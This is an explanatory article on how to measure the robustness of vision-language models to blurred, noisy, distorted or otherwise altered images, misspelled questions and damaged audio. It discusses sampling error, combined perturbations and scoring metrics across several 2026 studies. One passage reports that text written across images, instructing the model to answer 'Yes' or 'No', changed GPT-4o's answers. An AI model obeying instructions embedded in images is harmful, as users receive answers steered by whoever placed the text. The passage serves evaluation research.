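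In the tests by Saxena and colleagues, inverting the colours lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points on MMMU-Pro and 10.1 points on MMBench. For a single model on 532 MMMU-Pro items, the margin is 1.7 points even at the lowest rates in the table, so a drop of 1.4 could be chance. The largest margin in the table for 869 items is 3.4 points, so the drop on MMBench is clear even for a single model. Averaging over nine models narrows the margins, but by less than it would if the models made unrelated mistakes.

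Saxena and colleagues also call a condition "benign" if accuracy drops by no more than one point, which is about five of the 532 MMMU-Pro items. Suppose a condition has no true effect but on average turns 5% of answers wrong and another 5% correct. Chance alone would produce a drop of more than one point about 23% of the time. Chance can just as easily make a harmful condition look benign. Measuring a drop to within one point would take about 4,100 items at the rates in the table's middle column, more than twice as many as MMMU-Pro contains.

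### The worst of many conditions

Chance affects a model's worst result more than its average result. Even if no condition harms performance, some will show a drop by chance, and the worst-case score reflects the largest drop.

Suppose that none of 133 conditions truly lowers accuracy, and that each turns an average of 5% of answers wrong and 5% correct. With 532 items, the standard error of each drop is

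$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05+0.05}{532}}=0.0137$$

or 1.37 points. The largest of 133 independent values from a normal distribution is on average about 2.61 standard deviations above the mean. The largest observed drop would therefore average 1.37 × 2.61, or about 3.6 points, for a model that is not harmed at all. It would exceed 4.6 points in about one study in 20.

This bias is smaller in practice because real conditions are not independent. Weak and strong versions of the same blur tend to affect the same items. All 133 drops are also measured from the same clean score, so if that score is low by chance, they all look too small. When the clean run varies by chance as much as each perturbed run, sharing it gives any two drops a correlation of 0.5. That alone would reduce the average largest drop from 3.6 points to about 2.5.

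The shared clean run may also explain an odd result from Saxena and colleagues. Across the 133 conditions, Qwen3-VL-4B scored about half a point higher on average with altered MMMU-Pro images than with clean ones. That is fewer than three items, so a slightly unlucky clean run would be enough to produce it. Saxena and colleagues instead take the gain as confirmation that the model hardly relies on the images.

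The worst drops on MMBench were between 26 and 34 points, far too large to be chance. On MMMU-Pro, both Molmo2 models had a worst drop of 5.6 points, which probably reflects a real effect but may overstate it. Qwen3-VL-4B's worst drop on MMMU-Pro among the 42 mild conditions, 2.8 points, is the least convincing. If 5% of answers changed from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, the largest drop among 42 harmless, independent conditions would average about 3.0 points. Mild changes may affect fewer answers than that, in which case chance would explain less of the 2.8-point drop.

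One solution is to use the first sample only to find the worst condition, and then measure that condition's effect on new items. MMMU-Pro has about 1,200 items outside the sample of 532. Running them once clean and once under the worst condition would take about 2,400 answers per model, compared with 71,820 for the original tests. The drop measured on the new items would be free of the selection bias, and its margin would be about 1.9 points at the rates in the table's middle column.

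### Items that share a photograph

The formula for the standard error assumes that items are independent, but two questions about the same photograph may not be. If blur hides a small mug, a model may fail both "What colour is the mug?" and "Is there a mug on the table?" These errors share a cause, so counting them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

If every image has m questions and the changes in their results have an average correlation of r, the variance of the drop is larger by a factor of

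$$1+(m-1)r$$

The 1,500 questions that Wan and Wang used come from 1,065 images, an average of 1.4 per image. If results on questions about the same image have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average score is only about 4% higher than it would be with independent questions. POPE's three versions together have 18 questions per photograph. With the same correlation, its variance would be 2.7 times as large as with independent questions, and its 9,000 items would give about as much information as 3,300 independent ones.

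Wan and Wang account for shared images by resampling whole images instead of individual questions. They draw 1,065 images at random, with replacement, from the original 1,065, and keep all the questions for each image along with the results for every condition and model. They recalculate the score, repeat the process 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly both on the clean input and under each change alone, but it failed 28.7% of these under at least one combination of changes. The interval from resampling images is 25.1% to 32.6%, almost exactly as wide as the one from treating the 540 questions as independent. Shared images therefore made little difference in this study, but they could matter much more in a suite that includes POPE.

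Photographs can also appear in more than one dataset. VQAv2, OK-VQA, VSR and POPE take their photographs from COCO, and GQA takes its from Visual Genome, which overlaps with COCO. Results on two of these datasets may therefore agree partly because the datasets contain the same scenes, or even the same pictures. Researchers should match images across datasets before resampling, so that all the questions about one photograph stay together. They could also use only one question per photograph, which is easy with a dataset as large as VQAv2 but would limit POPE to 500 items.

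## Which perturbations should be run, alone and together?

A suite limited to noise and blur, or to the strongest setting of each perturbation, can miss some of the worst failures. Resampling an image or distorting its shape can lower a model's accuracy several times as much as adding noise does, and one kind of blur does more harm when it is mild than when it is strong. Models can also pass every test in which only the image or only the wording changes, then fail when both change. Builders can't run every combination of perturbations, so they have to decide which ones are worth the computation.

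### The main groups and their settings

Saxena and colleagues sort their 49 image changes into ten groups. The last column gives the mildest and strongest settings for one change in each group.

| Group | Changes | Example settings |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Gaussian, motion, defocus, glass, zoom | Gaussian: radius of 0.5 to 2.5 pixels |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, speckle, salt-and-pepper | Gaussian: standard deviation of 2% to 10% of the brightness range |
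| Weather | Fog, frost, snow, rain, spatter | Fog: 20% to 100% intensity |
| Digital | JPEG compression, pixelation | JPEG: quality 80 to 20 |
| Geometric | Rotation, shear, affine, perspective, elastic distortion | Rotation: 5 to 30 degrees |
| Occlusion | Centre, random, grid | Random: 5% to 25% of the area |
| Colour and tone | Ten changes to brightness, contrast, colour and similar properties | Darkening: to 70% or 10% of the original brightness |
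| Resolution | Downsampling, upsampling, sharpening, posterising, solarising | Upsampling: 1.5 to 6 times |
| Overlays | Text, watermark, border | Border: 10 to 60 pixels |
| On or off | Flips, greyscale, inversion and three others | None |

Text perturbations alter either characters or whole words. Wan and Wang use typing errors, neighbouring-key errors, look-alike characters, altered spacing and punctuation, and random capitals, with rules that protect the question's meaning. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also deletes words, shuffles them and breaks up sentences. Its strongest setting deletes 70% of the words, which can remove information needed to answer the question. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) rewords the text automatically and filters out versions whose meaning seems to have changed.

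Test suite builders choose different maximum strengths for the same perturbation. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 26 in Saxena and colleagues' suite and 30 in Wan and Wang's. Kang and colleagues go up to 90, apparently on the same scale. Noise was the most damaging of Kang and colleagues' 14 perturbations, lowering scores by an average of 11.4 points, but Gaussian noise was not among the five most damaging changes for any of Saxena and colleagues' nine directly answering models. The models and questions differ too, but a claim that models tolerate noise means little without the noise level.

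### Is a stronger change always harder?

Making a single perturbation stronger usually makes the test harder. Saxena and colleagues found that accuracy on MMBench fell by more than three points in 7% of model-perturbation pairs at the mildest setting, 18% at the middle one and 45% at the strongest. Enlarging the image 1.5 times lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average, enlarging it three times by 16, and enlarging it six times by 31.

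Strength is a poor guide when comparing different perturbations. Mild glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels as if the scene were behind frosted glass, cost an average of 8.1 points on MMBench. Darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness cost only 1.6. (The paper also gives an average of 4.0 for the three Qwen models, which cannot be right, because only about 3.1% of their answers went from correct to wrong.)

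Glass blur even did less harm at higher severity settings. It lowered scores by an average of about 8 points at the mildest setting and 5.7 at the strongest, and the harm decreased in all four model families. Saxena and colleagues list only one parameter for it, the width of the blur. If glass blur moves pixels equally far at every level, a wider blur may smooth away the jagged edges this creates, so the "strongest" version could be easier to read.

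Saxena and colleagues counted how often a perturbation's three settings were out of order, meaning that a milder setting lowered the score more than the next one up. This happened in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They attribute these reversals to real model behaviour because their runs are repeatable, but repeatable results can still depend on which items happened to be in the sample. If all three settings were harmless and their small measured drops came in random order, they would be out of order five times in six. On MMMU-Pro, half of the strongest settings lowered the score by no more than a point, so chance could explain many of the reversals there. The evidence from glass blur is much better because the drops are large and most models show the same pattern.

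A suite that ran only the strongest settings would therefore understate the harm from glass blur, because a mild version is worse. A suite limited to noise and blur would miss more. Zoom blur, the most damaging of Saxena and colleagues' nine noise and blur perturbations, lowered scores by about 12 points at its strongest, whereas the strongest elastic distortion lowered them by 25 and the strongest upsampling by up to 34. Heavy JPEG compression lowered scores for the Qwen and InternVL families by less than one point, although many people would expect a larger effect.

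Saxena and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that distortion and resampling disturb the image encoder's patches, while darkening leaves their arrangement intact. If upsampling keeps the whole picture, it removes no information, so part of the damage may come from how each model resizes large images. Either way, a test suite should include at least one geometric change and one resampling change, each at a mild and a strong setting.

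### Failures that appear only in combination

Wan and Wang ran the most complete test of combinations, M³-Test, in November 2026. Each of its 400 pairings of an image change with a text change reuses the altered image and altered question from the 40 single-change tests. When a model fails a pairing, the researchers can therefore check whether it passed with each change alone.

Failures that appear only when perturbations are combined can be rare. On the question that Qwen2.5-VL answered "black" until slight blur and look-alike characters were combined, the model passed all 40 single tests and all 25 pairings of the strongest settings. It failed only four of the 400 pairings, all of which combined blur with look-alike characters.

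These failures don't show up in average accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL scored 71.5% on clean inputs, 69.4% on average when one input changed and 67.3% when both did. Its average loss from image changes and its average loss from text changes add up to 4.2 points, the same as its measured loss when both changed. For the other three models, the sum is within 0.1 points of the measured loss.

Wan and Wang therefore count questions as well as answers. Of the questions that pass the clean and single tests, let A be the set that fail at least one of the 400 pairings. For a smaller selection of pairings T, let P be the set that pass every test in T. Discovery is the share of the vulnerable questions that the selection finds, and residual failure is the share of passing questions that would fail a pairing outside it:

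$$D(T)=\frac{|A\setminus P|}{|A|},\qquad R(T)=\frac{|A\cap P|}{|P|}$$

Qwen2.5-VL passed the clean and single-perturbation tests on 540 questions, but failed at least one pairing on 155 of them. The 25 strongest pairings exposed 92 of those 155 questions, a discovery rate of 59%. The model passed all 25 pairings on the other 448 questions, but failed another pairing on 63 of them, a residual failure rate of 14%.

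| Model | Questions passing all single tests | Failed some pairing | Joint answers that failed | Residual failure after 25 strongest pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 1.05% | 42.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 21.3% | 0.30% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 0.51% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 0.42% | 11.4% |

Wan and Wang also tried the 100 pairings in which the image and text changes are equally strong. The residual failure was still 8.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 7.1% for Qwen3-VL.

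The strongest settings miss some failures partly because they do not include all the changes made at weaker settings. The program picks new letters to alter at each strength, so a moderate setting may misspell a crucial word that the strongest setting leaves unchanged. Similarly, an image may become brighter at one strength and darker at the next. Pairing the strongest image changes with the second-strongest text changes exposed Qwen2.5-VL failures on more than half of the questions where the 25 strongest pairings had missed them.

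### Are these failures genuine?

Wan and Wang's reruns, which reproduced about 90% of the joint failures, also support the counts of vulnerable questions. Qwen2.5-VL again failed 151 of its 155 vulnerable questions under at least one pairing, and Qwen3-VL again failed 161 of its 170. When they also reran the clean version and the two single-change versions, the model again passed all three and failed the pairing in about 85% of the original joint failures.

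Grading errors matter slightly more than random variation. Manual review covered only questions that had failed a single pairing, and about a fifth of the failures checked were not confirmed. Qwen2.5-VL had 37 such questions. If a fifth of them were not vulnerable, its share of vulnerable questions would fall from 28.7% to about 27.3%. The grading also penalised answers that broke the instruction to be brief, but scoring only the meaning gives similar shares of 29.8% and 25.8%.

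Most joint failures may be the sum of two small effects. Duan and colleagues tested this on image-text matching, reasoning about pairs of images, and visual question answering. They generated altered images and texts for eight models and compared each joint input with the original and with the versions where only the image or only the text was changed. A judging model first checked that all four inputs had the same correct answer. The checks rejected 22.5% of the apparent joint failures, mostly because of problems with the joint input.

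For models that expose their probabilities, Duan and colleagues measured the margin η, the log probability of the best correct answer minus that of the wrong answer the model gave to the joint input. If the two changes merely add up, the joint margin should be

$$\eta_{\text{predicted}}=\eta_{\text{image}}+\eta_{\text{text}}-\eta_{\text{clean}}$$

Suppose the clean margin is 3.0, blur alone reduces it to 1.2 and a typing error alone reduces it to 1.4. The model still prefers the correct answer under either perturbation alone. Subtracting both drops (1.8 and 1.6) from the clean margin gives a predicted joint margin of −0.4, so the model would prefer the wrong answer under both together. Addition failed to predict only 16.5% of the joint failures that Duan and colleagues could score this way. They used a generative model to edit the images, so the share may differ for blur and typing errors.

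Additive failures still matter to someone building a test suite, because a user who sends a blurred photograph with a misspelled question gets a wrong answer whether or not the two effects are additive. But additive failures make it less likely that models have a special weakness in combining damaged inputs.

### Which combinations should come first?

Few builders can run 400 pairings on every question. Wan and Wang tested whether results from other models could help choose which pairings to try first. They divided the images into five groups, ranked the pairings by how often they caused three models to fail on four of the groups, and then tried them in that order on the fourth model, using the remaining group.

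They compared this order with random choice, strongest-first and pairwise covering arrays, a standard method in software testing. Each test here combines an image change, its strength, a text change and its strength. A pairwise covering array includes every pair of values for any two of these four settings at least once, which takes at least 25 tests. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that each order found within 25 tests per question.

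| Order | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array | 51% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest first | 61% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Learned from the other three models | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

Strongest-first does better here than the 25 strongest pairings did above because this comparison skips duplicate inputs and tests the next one instead. The learned order has its biggest advantage when there are few tests. With ten tests per question, it found about 70% of the vulnerable questions for the Qwen models, compared with about 30% for strongest-first.

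The two Qwen models are related, so an order learned from one could work unusually well for testing the other. But the order also worked well for LLaVA-1.5, which has no close relative in the study. For BLIP-2, the gain over strongest-first is small enough to be due to chance.

Collecting the earlier results took 327,000 to 420,000 calls to the other three models, while testing a new model on 300 questions took 10,000 to 13,000. The method therefore saves computation only for a team that already has such results, for example from testing previous versions of its own model. It also cannot rank perturbations that nobody has run. Wan and Wang's 400 pairings include no geometric changes or resampling, so their ranking omits the changes that did the most damage in Saxena and colleagues' tests.

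### Does one failure in 400 matter?

A question counts as vulnerable if it fails any pairing, so adding perturbations can only raise the share of vulnerable questions. With five image changes and five text changes, Wan and Wang found average shares of 28.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and 25.8% for Qwen3-VL. With three of each, the averages fell to 16.4% and 15.1%. The higher figures therefore describe these models on this set of tests, not a general rate of hidden failure.

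The failures are concentrated in a minority of fragile questions, so they are not just random errors accumulating over many attempts. If Qwen2.5-VL's failures fell at random at its overall rate of 0.51%, about 87% of questions would fail at least one of the 400 pairings. Only 28.7% did, and those questions failed about seven pairings each on average.

A harder objection is that Wan and Wang ran ten times as many joint tests as single ones, and the joint inputs were more damaged. Pairing two image changes, such as blur and noise, might also make models fail questions they answer correctly under each change alone. Wan and Wang did not run that comparison, so their results do not show that changing both the image and the text is especially harmful.

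The relevant figure depends on the use. If every pairing is equally likely and a user asks one of these questions once, the Qwen models fail less than 0.6% of the time. The larger figure matters to a developer who expects the same request many times under varied conditions and needs it to work every time. A developer who knows how often blur, poor light and typing errors occur in practice can weight the conditions by those frequencies.

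Small combined changes are probably more common in practice than extreme ones. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) used a program to search for changes that made four models mislocate objects in ImageNet and driving pictures. In several setups, changing both the image and the text caused at least as many errors as changing only one, with smaller changes to each. People judged the altered inputs understandable enough in 60 to 76% of assessments, so a sizeable share of the inputs may have been unfair tests.

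Realistic images can also be difficult in ways that standard filters do not imitate. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups difficulties a robot might meet, such as transparent objects, unusual camera angles, glare and clutter, by material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry. On pairs of original and edited scenes, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 35.5% for the Qwen3-VL family and from 64.3% to 40.1% for Qwen3.6. InternVL3.5 barely changed, from 10.0% to 9.9%, but its accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall.

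### Adding sound

Kang and colleagues extended joint testing to models that take text, audio, and images or video. They used 273 multiple-choice items from three datasets: 100 from Social-IQ, which asks about social situations in videos, 77 from OmniBench and 96 from VALOR. They tested 14 models with four text, seven visual and three audio perturbations, each at four strengths. They also tested four of the models with 29 combinations of two or three damaged inputs.

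At the strongest setting, deleting words and shuffling them each lowered scores by about 11 points on average, almost as much as visual noise did. Muting part of the audio or cutting it out lowered scores by about 7 points. Lower resolution and defocus blur had little effect, so the choice of perturbation mattered at least as much as the choice of input.

Kang and colleagues' most surprising finding is that, under heavy visual noise, all 14 models did worse with 30% of the words deleted than with 70%, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The researchers suggest that models rely differently on a noisy image when the text is obviously damaged. But a two-point gap is only five or six items, and the models answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 14 separate experiments would be. Kang and colleagues also describe this mix of light text damage and heavy noise as the worst combination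 for all four models tested in depth, but their table shows that a three-way combination was worse for Gemini 3.1 Pro and slightly worse for MiniCPM-o 4.5.

Another reason for doubt is that, with 70% of the words deleted, adding heavy noise to the images raised accuracy for all four models, from 72.6% to 77.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Noise is unlikely to help, so the single and joint runs probably differed in some other way, such as which words the program deleted.

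Differences between the items tested are a clearer problem for audio. Annotators removed altered clips and images that they could no longer interpret, including 56% of the clips with the most muting. The remaining items were probably easier, which would explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.3% under one mixture of noise and muting but 84.2% on the full clean set. Removing items also casts doubt on the finding that perturbations applied together lowered scores, on average, by less than the sum of their separate losses.

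A comparison on matched items gives better evidence. Kang and colleagues selected altered items that people could still answer and whose reference answers were still valid, then compared each with its clean version. The most damaging combination of text and visual changes lowered the models' accuracy by 12.0 points and people's by 3.2. With audio damaged as well, the models lost 15.5 points and people 4.6.

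## How is one model's robustness scored?

A suite produces thousands of right and wrong answers for each model, and the choice of score can change how robust the model appears. When Saxena and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B, its accuracy fell by at most 26.3 percentage points on MMBench and 7.4 on MMMU-Pro. But as a share of the accuracy that the images had contributed, the drop was larger on MMMU-Pro.

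### Scores built from accuracy drops

An accuracy drop compares the clean run with one condition, so 133 conditions give 133 drops. The table shows four ways to summarise them for Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Score | What it measures | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drop | Average loss over all conditions, in points | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| Worst drop | Largest loss under any one condition, in points | 26.3 | 7.4 |
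| Share retained | Accuracy under the worst condition, as a share of clean accuracy | 70% | 76% |
| Severe-failure rate | Share of conditions that cost more than a tenth of clean accuracy | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The mean drop gives every condition equal weight, but users rarely meet every condition equally often. It also depends on which conditions the test's builder chose. Saxena and colleagues ran 30 conditions that alter colour and tone but only six that compress or pixelate the image. Adding more harmless conditions would lower the mean drop even if the model stayed the same.

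The worst drop matters to someone who can't tolerate a single large failure. It depends on the harshest setting tested (here, enlarging the image six times), and chance inflates it when there are many conditions.

The severe-failure rate measures how common large losses are, but the threshold for a large loss depends on the dataset. On MMBench a severe failure means losing more than 8.8 points, while on MMMU-Pro 3.2 points is enough. Five of the 133 conditions counted as severe on each dataset.

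The share of clean accuracy a model retains makes it easier to compare models with different clean accuracy, but it includes correct answers that never depended on the image. With no image, Qwen3-VL-4B kept 45% of its clean accuracy on MMBench and 77% on MMMU-Pro. The 76% it kept under the worst condition on MMMU-Pro therefore does not show that it is robust.

The model that retains the largest share of its accuracy is not always the best choice. Ishmam and colleagues tested six models on VQAv2 and found that ViLT, an older model, lost the smallest share of its accuracy, 7.8% on average. LLaVA-13B lost 9.2% but was still more accurate than ViLT under all 14 corruptions.

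Some scores also depend on which other models are in the study. Mean corruption error, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced for image classifiers, divides a model's error rate E by that of a reference model. For a corruption c at severities s,

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_s E^{\mathrm{model}}_{c,s}}{\sum_s E^{\mathrm{ref}}_{c,s}}$$

and the score is the average over all corruptions. Against Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-VL-4B has a mean corruption error of 77.5% on MMBench, which looks like a sign of robustness. But it already made only 79% as many errors as Gemma on clean images, so the score mostly reflects its higher clean accuracy.

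Ishmam and colleagues combine five error measures into one score. They first rescale each measure so that the lowest value in the study becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Adding one very fragile model to the study can therefore change every other model's score.

### Answers that change

The flip rate is the share of items on which a model's answer changes, whether or not the original answer was correct. It measures instability that the accuracy drop can hide. For example, two models could each answer 80 of 100 items correctly with clean images and 70 with blurred ones, yet change their answers on different numbers of items.

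| Clean run, then blurred run | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct both times | 68 | 58 |
| Correct, then wrong | 12 | 22 |
| Wrong, then correct | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong both times, same answer | 15 | 3 |
| Wrong both times, different answer | 3 | 5 |
| **Accuracy drop** | **10 points** | **10 points** |
| **Flip rate** | **17%** | **39%** |

Model B loses almost twice as many correct answers as Model A, but its overall drop doesn't show this because 12 of its other answers became correct. Similarly, Qwen3-VL-4B's mean drop on MMMU-Pro was close to zero, although in an average condition about 2.4% of its answers went from correct to wrong and 2.8% went from wrong to correct.

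Changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect accuracy, but they can be common. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), a text-only study that presented each multiple-choice question in eight ways, reports such changes on 15.8% and 18.4% of the questions in two disciplines.

A low flip rate alone doesn't show that a model is good, because a model that answers "yes" to everything never changes its answer.

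Published flip rates can also differ in which answers they count and what they divide by. Saxena and colleagues count only answers that go from correct to wrong, and they give two rates for Qwen3-VL-8B under the strongest upsampling, 36.3% in one table and 32.4% in another. The first table seems to divide by the items the model answered correctly on the clean run, and the second by all items. The model's clean accuracy was 90.2%, and dividing 32.4% by 90.2% gives 35.9%, which explains most of the gap.

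### Comparing the loss with what the image adds

Saxena and colleagues also compare the accuracy drop with the visual gain. Their relative corruption error is the drop as a share of that gain:

$$\mathrm{RCE}_c=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_c}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{no\ image}}}\times 100\%$$

At 0%, the damage to the image cost nothing. At 100%, the model did no better with the damaged image than with none.

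On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 88.4% with clean images and 40.2% without them, so its visual gain was 48.2 points. Its worst drop was 26.3 points, under the strongest upsampling. Dividing that drop by the visual gain gives a relative corruption error of 55%.

On MMMU-Pro, the model scored 31.5% with clean images and 24.4% without them, a visual gain of only 7.1 points. The largest drop from damaged images was 7.4 points, or 104% of that gain. Saxena and colleagues call conditions above 100% "truly adversarial" because the model does worse with the damaged image than with no image.

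That is possible in principle, because a distorted graph could lead a model to a wrong reading that it would not have guessed. But here the difference comes down to a single question. The accuracies and drops that Saxena and colleagues publish for individual models on MMMU-Pro fit whole numbers out of 324, not out of the 532 items they describe sampling. The model therefore seems to have answered 102 items correctly with clean images, 79 without images and 78 under the worst condition. (If only 324 items counted, margins of error on this dataset are also about 28% wider than they would be with 532. The MMBench figures fit 853 items instead of 869, which makes little difference.)

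A small visual gain also makes the ratio, the relative corruption error, unstable. Suppose half of the 79 items answered correctly without the image were also answered correctly with it. The visual gain of 7.1 points would then have a 95% margin of about 6.1 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 points. Even if the drop were exactly 7.4 points, the relative corruption error could range from 56% to about 700%. On MMBench, the margin on the visual gain is at most 4.7 points, which would keep the ratio between 50% and 60%.

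The average over all conditions has the same weakness. Qwen3-VL-4B's mean relative corruption error on MMMU-Pro is −6.8%, which taken literally means that damaging the images helped. The model scored higher in 99 of the 133 conditions than on the clean run, but a slightly unlucky clean run could explain this. Three more correct answers on the clean run, with everything else unchanged, would have raised the mean to about +5.5%.

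Researchers should therefore report the drop and the visual gain alongside the ratio. They can also calculate an interval for the ratio by resampling items and recalculating the clean, damaged and image-free scores on each resample. If the interval for the visual gain comes close to zero, it is better not to calculate the ratio.

### Stability under tiny changes

Rosenfeld and colleagues scored models by changed answers instead of lost accuracy. They call an item visually stable if the answer to the original image stays the same for all 27 slightly altered versions. For each item they also calculate the entropy of the answers,

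$$H=-\sum_a p_a\log p_a$$

where p is the share of versions that received answer a. Entropy is zero if every answer is the same. With 28 answers, counting the original, one "no" among 27 "yes" answers gives an entropy of 0.15, while an even split gives 0.69.

The table shows their results on NaturalBench. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini only on its first 560 images.

| Model | Altered versions that changed the answer | Items with at least one change |
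|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 23% |
| InternVL | 6% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 36% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 93% |

A user who sends one slightly shifted or resized photograph to Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about a 7% chance of getting a different answer, but for more than a third of the items, the answer changed at least once in 27 attempts.

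GPT-4o's 93% is also misleading, because it comes almost entirely from text written across the image, such as an instruction to answer "Yes", which is not a harmless change. This text changed at least one answer for 92% of the images, while moving the image sideways did so for only 19%. In a separate breakdown of the text's effects, accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes" fell from 73% to 52% when the text called for "No". It rose to 81% when the text called for "Yes", but this does not mean that the model's image recognition improved.

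LLaVA-1.5, one of the older models, was the most stable. This may be partly because it shrinks images to 336 by 336 pixels, which would make a shift of a few pixels in a large photograph even smaller.

Robustness also varies by question type. On SeedBench, at least one sideways shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer on 31% of counting questions, compared with 14% of questions about the scene as a whole.

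Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that stable answers are more likely to be correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of all NaturalBench items correctly and 88% of the visually stable ones. They then had a language model reword each question ten times and translate it into 11 languages. Accuracy was 91% on the 43% of items where the answer stayed the same across all the visual changes, rewordings and translations.

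Accuracy on the visually unstable items must have been much lower. The share of stable items is 71% in one of the paper's tables, which would make accuracy on the unstable items 56%. Another table implies a share of 64%, which would make it 62%. NaturalBench questions offer two answers, so the model was not far above chance on these items.

The link most likely exists because uncertain answers are both easier to change and more often wrong. Visual stability correlated with the model's confidence at 0.76. Confidence also explained about three quarters of the connection between visual stability and stability under rewording.

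Stability can also help predict whether a different model is right. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers from the stability of smaller open models. At 92% precision, the classifier identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21% using Gemini's own confidence. Gemini was right on 82% of the items overall, so the improvement is useful but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Stability can help flag likely errors, but it can't replace checking the reference answer, since 12% of Qwen's visually stable answers were wrong.

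### Being right every time

A stricter score gives credit for an item only if the model answers every version of it correctly. This suits an automated process in which one failure is costly. If each of k independent answers has probability p of being correct, then

$$P_{\text{at least one}}=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad P_{\text{all}}=p^k$$

The first formula describes what a model can do at its best, and the second describes what a user can rely on.

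*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that most people find easy. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related variants. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and they could solve every family when given several tries. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

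Some of this fall is simple arithmetic. A model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all of four independent answers right 89% of the time, and all of sixteen only 61%. An all-correct score therefore means little unless we know how many answers it requires.

The exam also favors easy questions that models get wrong, because Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly at least once in four tries. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it makes models look less reliable than they would on a typical set of easy questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

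Counting only the questions a model answers correctly on every attempt can separate models that score about the same when one correct attempt is enough. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered each of 161 questions about scientific images three times. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each answered about three quarters of the questions correctly at least once, but Kimi answered only 45% correctly all three times, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

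Neither benchmark measures robustness to damaged images. To measure it with an all-correct score, a researcher should repeat the clean run as many times as there are altered versions. If a model gets 89% of items right in all four clean runs and 80% right in all four altered versions, the alterations account for about 9 points. Comparing the 80% with the model's 97% on a single clean run would make the drop look like 17 points.

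### When identical inputs get different answers

Interpreting a flip rate also requires repeated clean runs, because some answers change without any perturbation. In *Robots in the City* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model chose between two images. When the researchers repeated the same trial, the models made the same choice 81% and 82% of the time. When they swapped the images' positions, this fell to 74% and 75%. The swapped trials alone would give a flip rate of about 26%, but about 19% of choices changed even when the trial was identical. The task had no correct answer, and close choices were the least stable, so flip rates may be lower when one answer is clearly right.

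Greedy decoding keeps this variation small. In Wan and Wang's reruns, all 325 clean answers were correct again, as were all but 14 of 4,599 answers to inputs with a single change. But greedy decoding is not always available. Saxena and colleagues had to use random sampling for the Qwen Thinking models, so some of those models' answers may have changed because of the sampling rather than the images. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) notes that models accessed through a company's servers can also vary at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice.

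The prompt is another source of variation. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports tests of text-only models with 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of worked examples. Accuracy on the same 2,365 questions varied by 4 points for one small Qwen model and by 26 for another. Using the same prompt in the clean and perturbed runs prevents such differences from being mistaken for an effect of the perturbation. The drop could still differ with another prompt, so a builder should, if possible, repeat a few important conditions with a second prompt.

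### Extracting and grading the answer

Extracting the answer from a response can go wrong. Saxena and colleagues asked models to reply with only an option's letter, or to reason first and put the letter on the last line. The Thinking models could write up to 8,192 tokens. If a blurred image made one of them reason longer and reach that limit before answering, there would be no letter to extract, and the item could count as a visual failure even if the reasoning was leading to the right answer.

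Researchers also have to decide what to do with responses that contain no valid answer. *Pseudowords as probes* excluded them, which removed roughly 14% to 30% of one model's trials, depending on the condition. In a robustness test, this choice can reverse the result. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 items correctly on the clean run. With blurred images, it gives 70 correct answers, 12 wrong ones and 18 unusable ones. If unusable responses count as wrong, accuracy falls by 10 points. If they are excluded, accuracy is 85% (70 of 82), and blur seems to have helped. A results table should therefore show how many responses were unusable in each condition.

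Open-ended answers are harder to grade. VQAv2 compares the model's answer with answers from several people and gives a third of the credit for each match, up to full credit for three or more. A model that switches from one reasonable word to another can therefore lose credit without making a real mistake.

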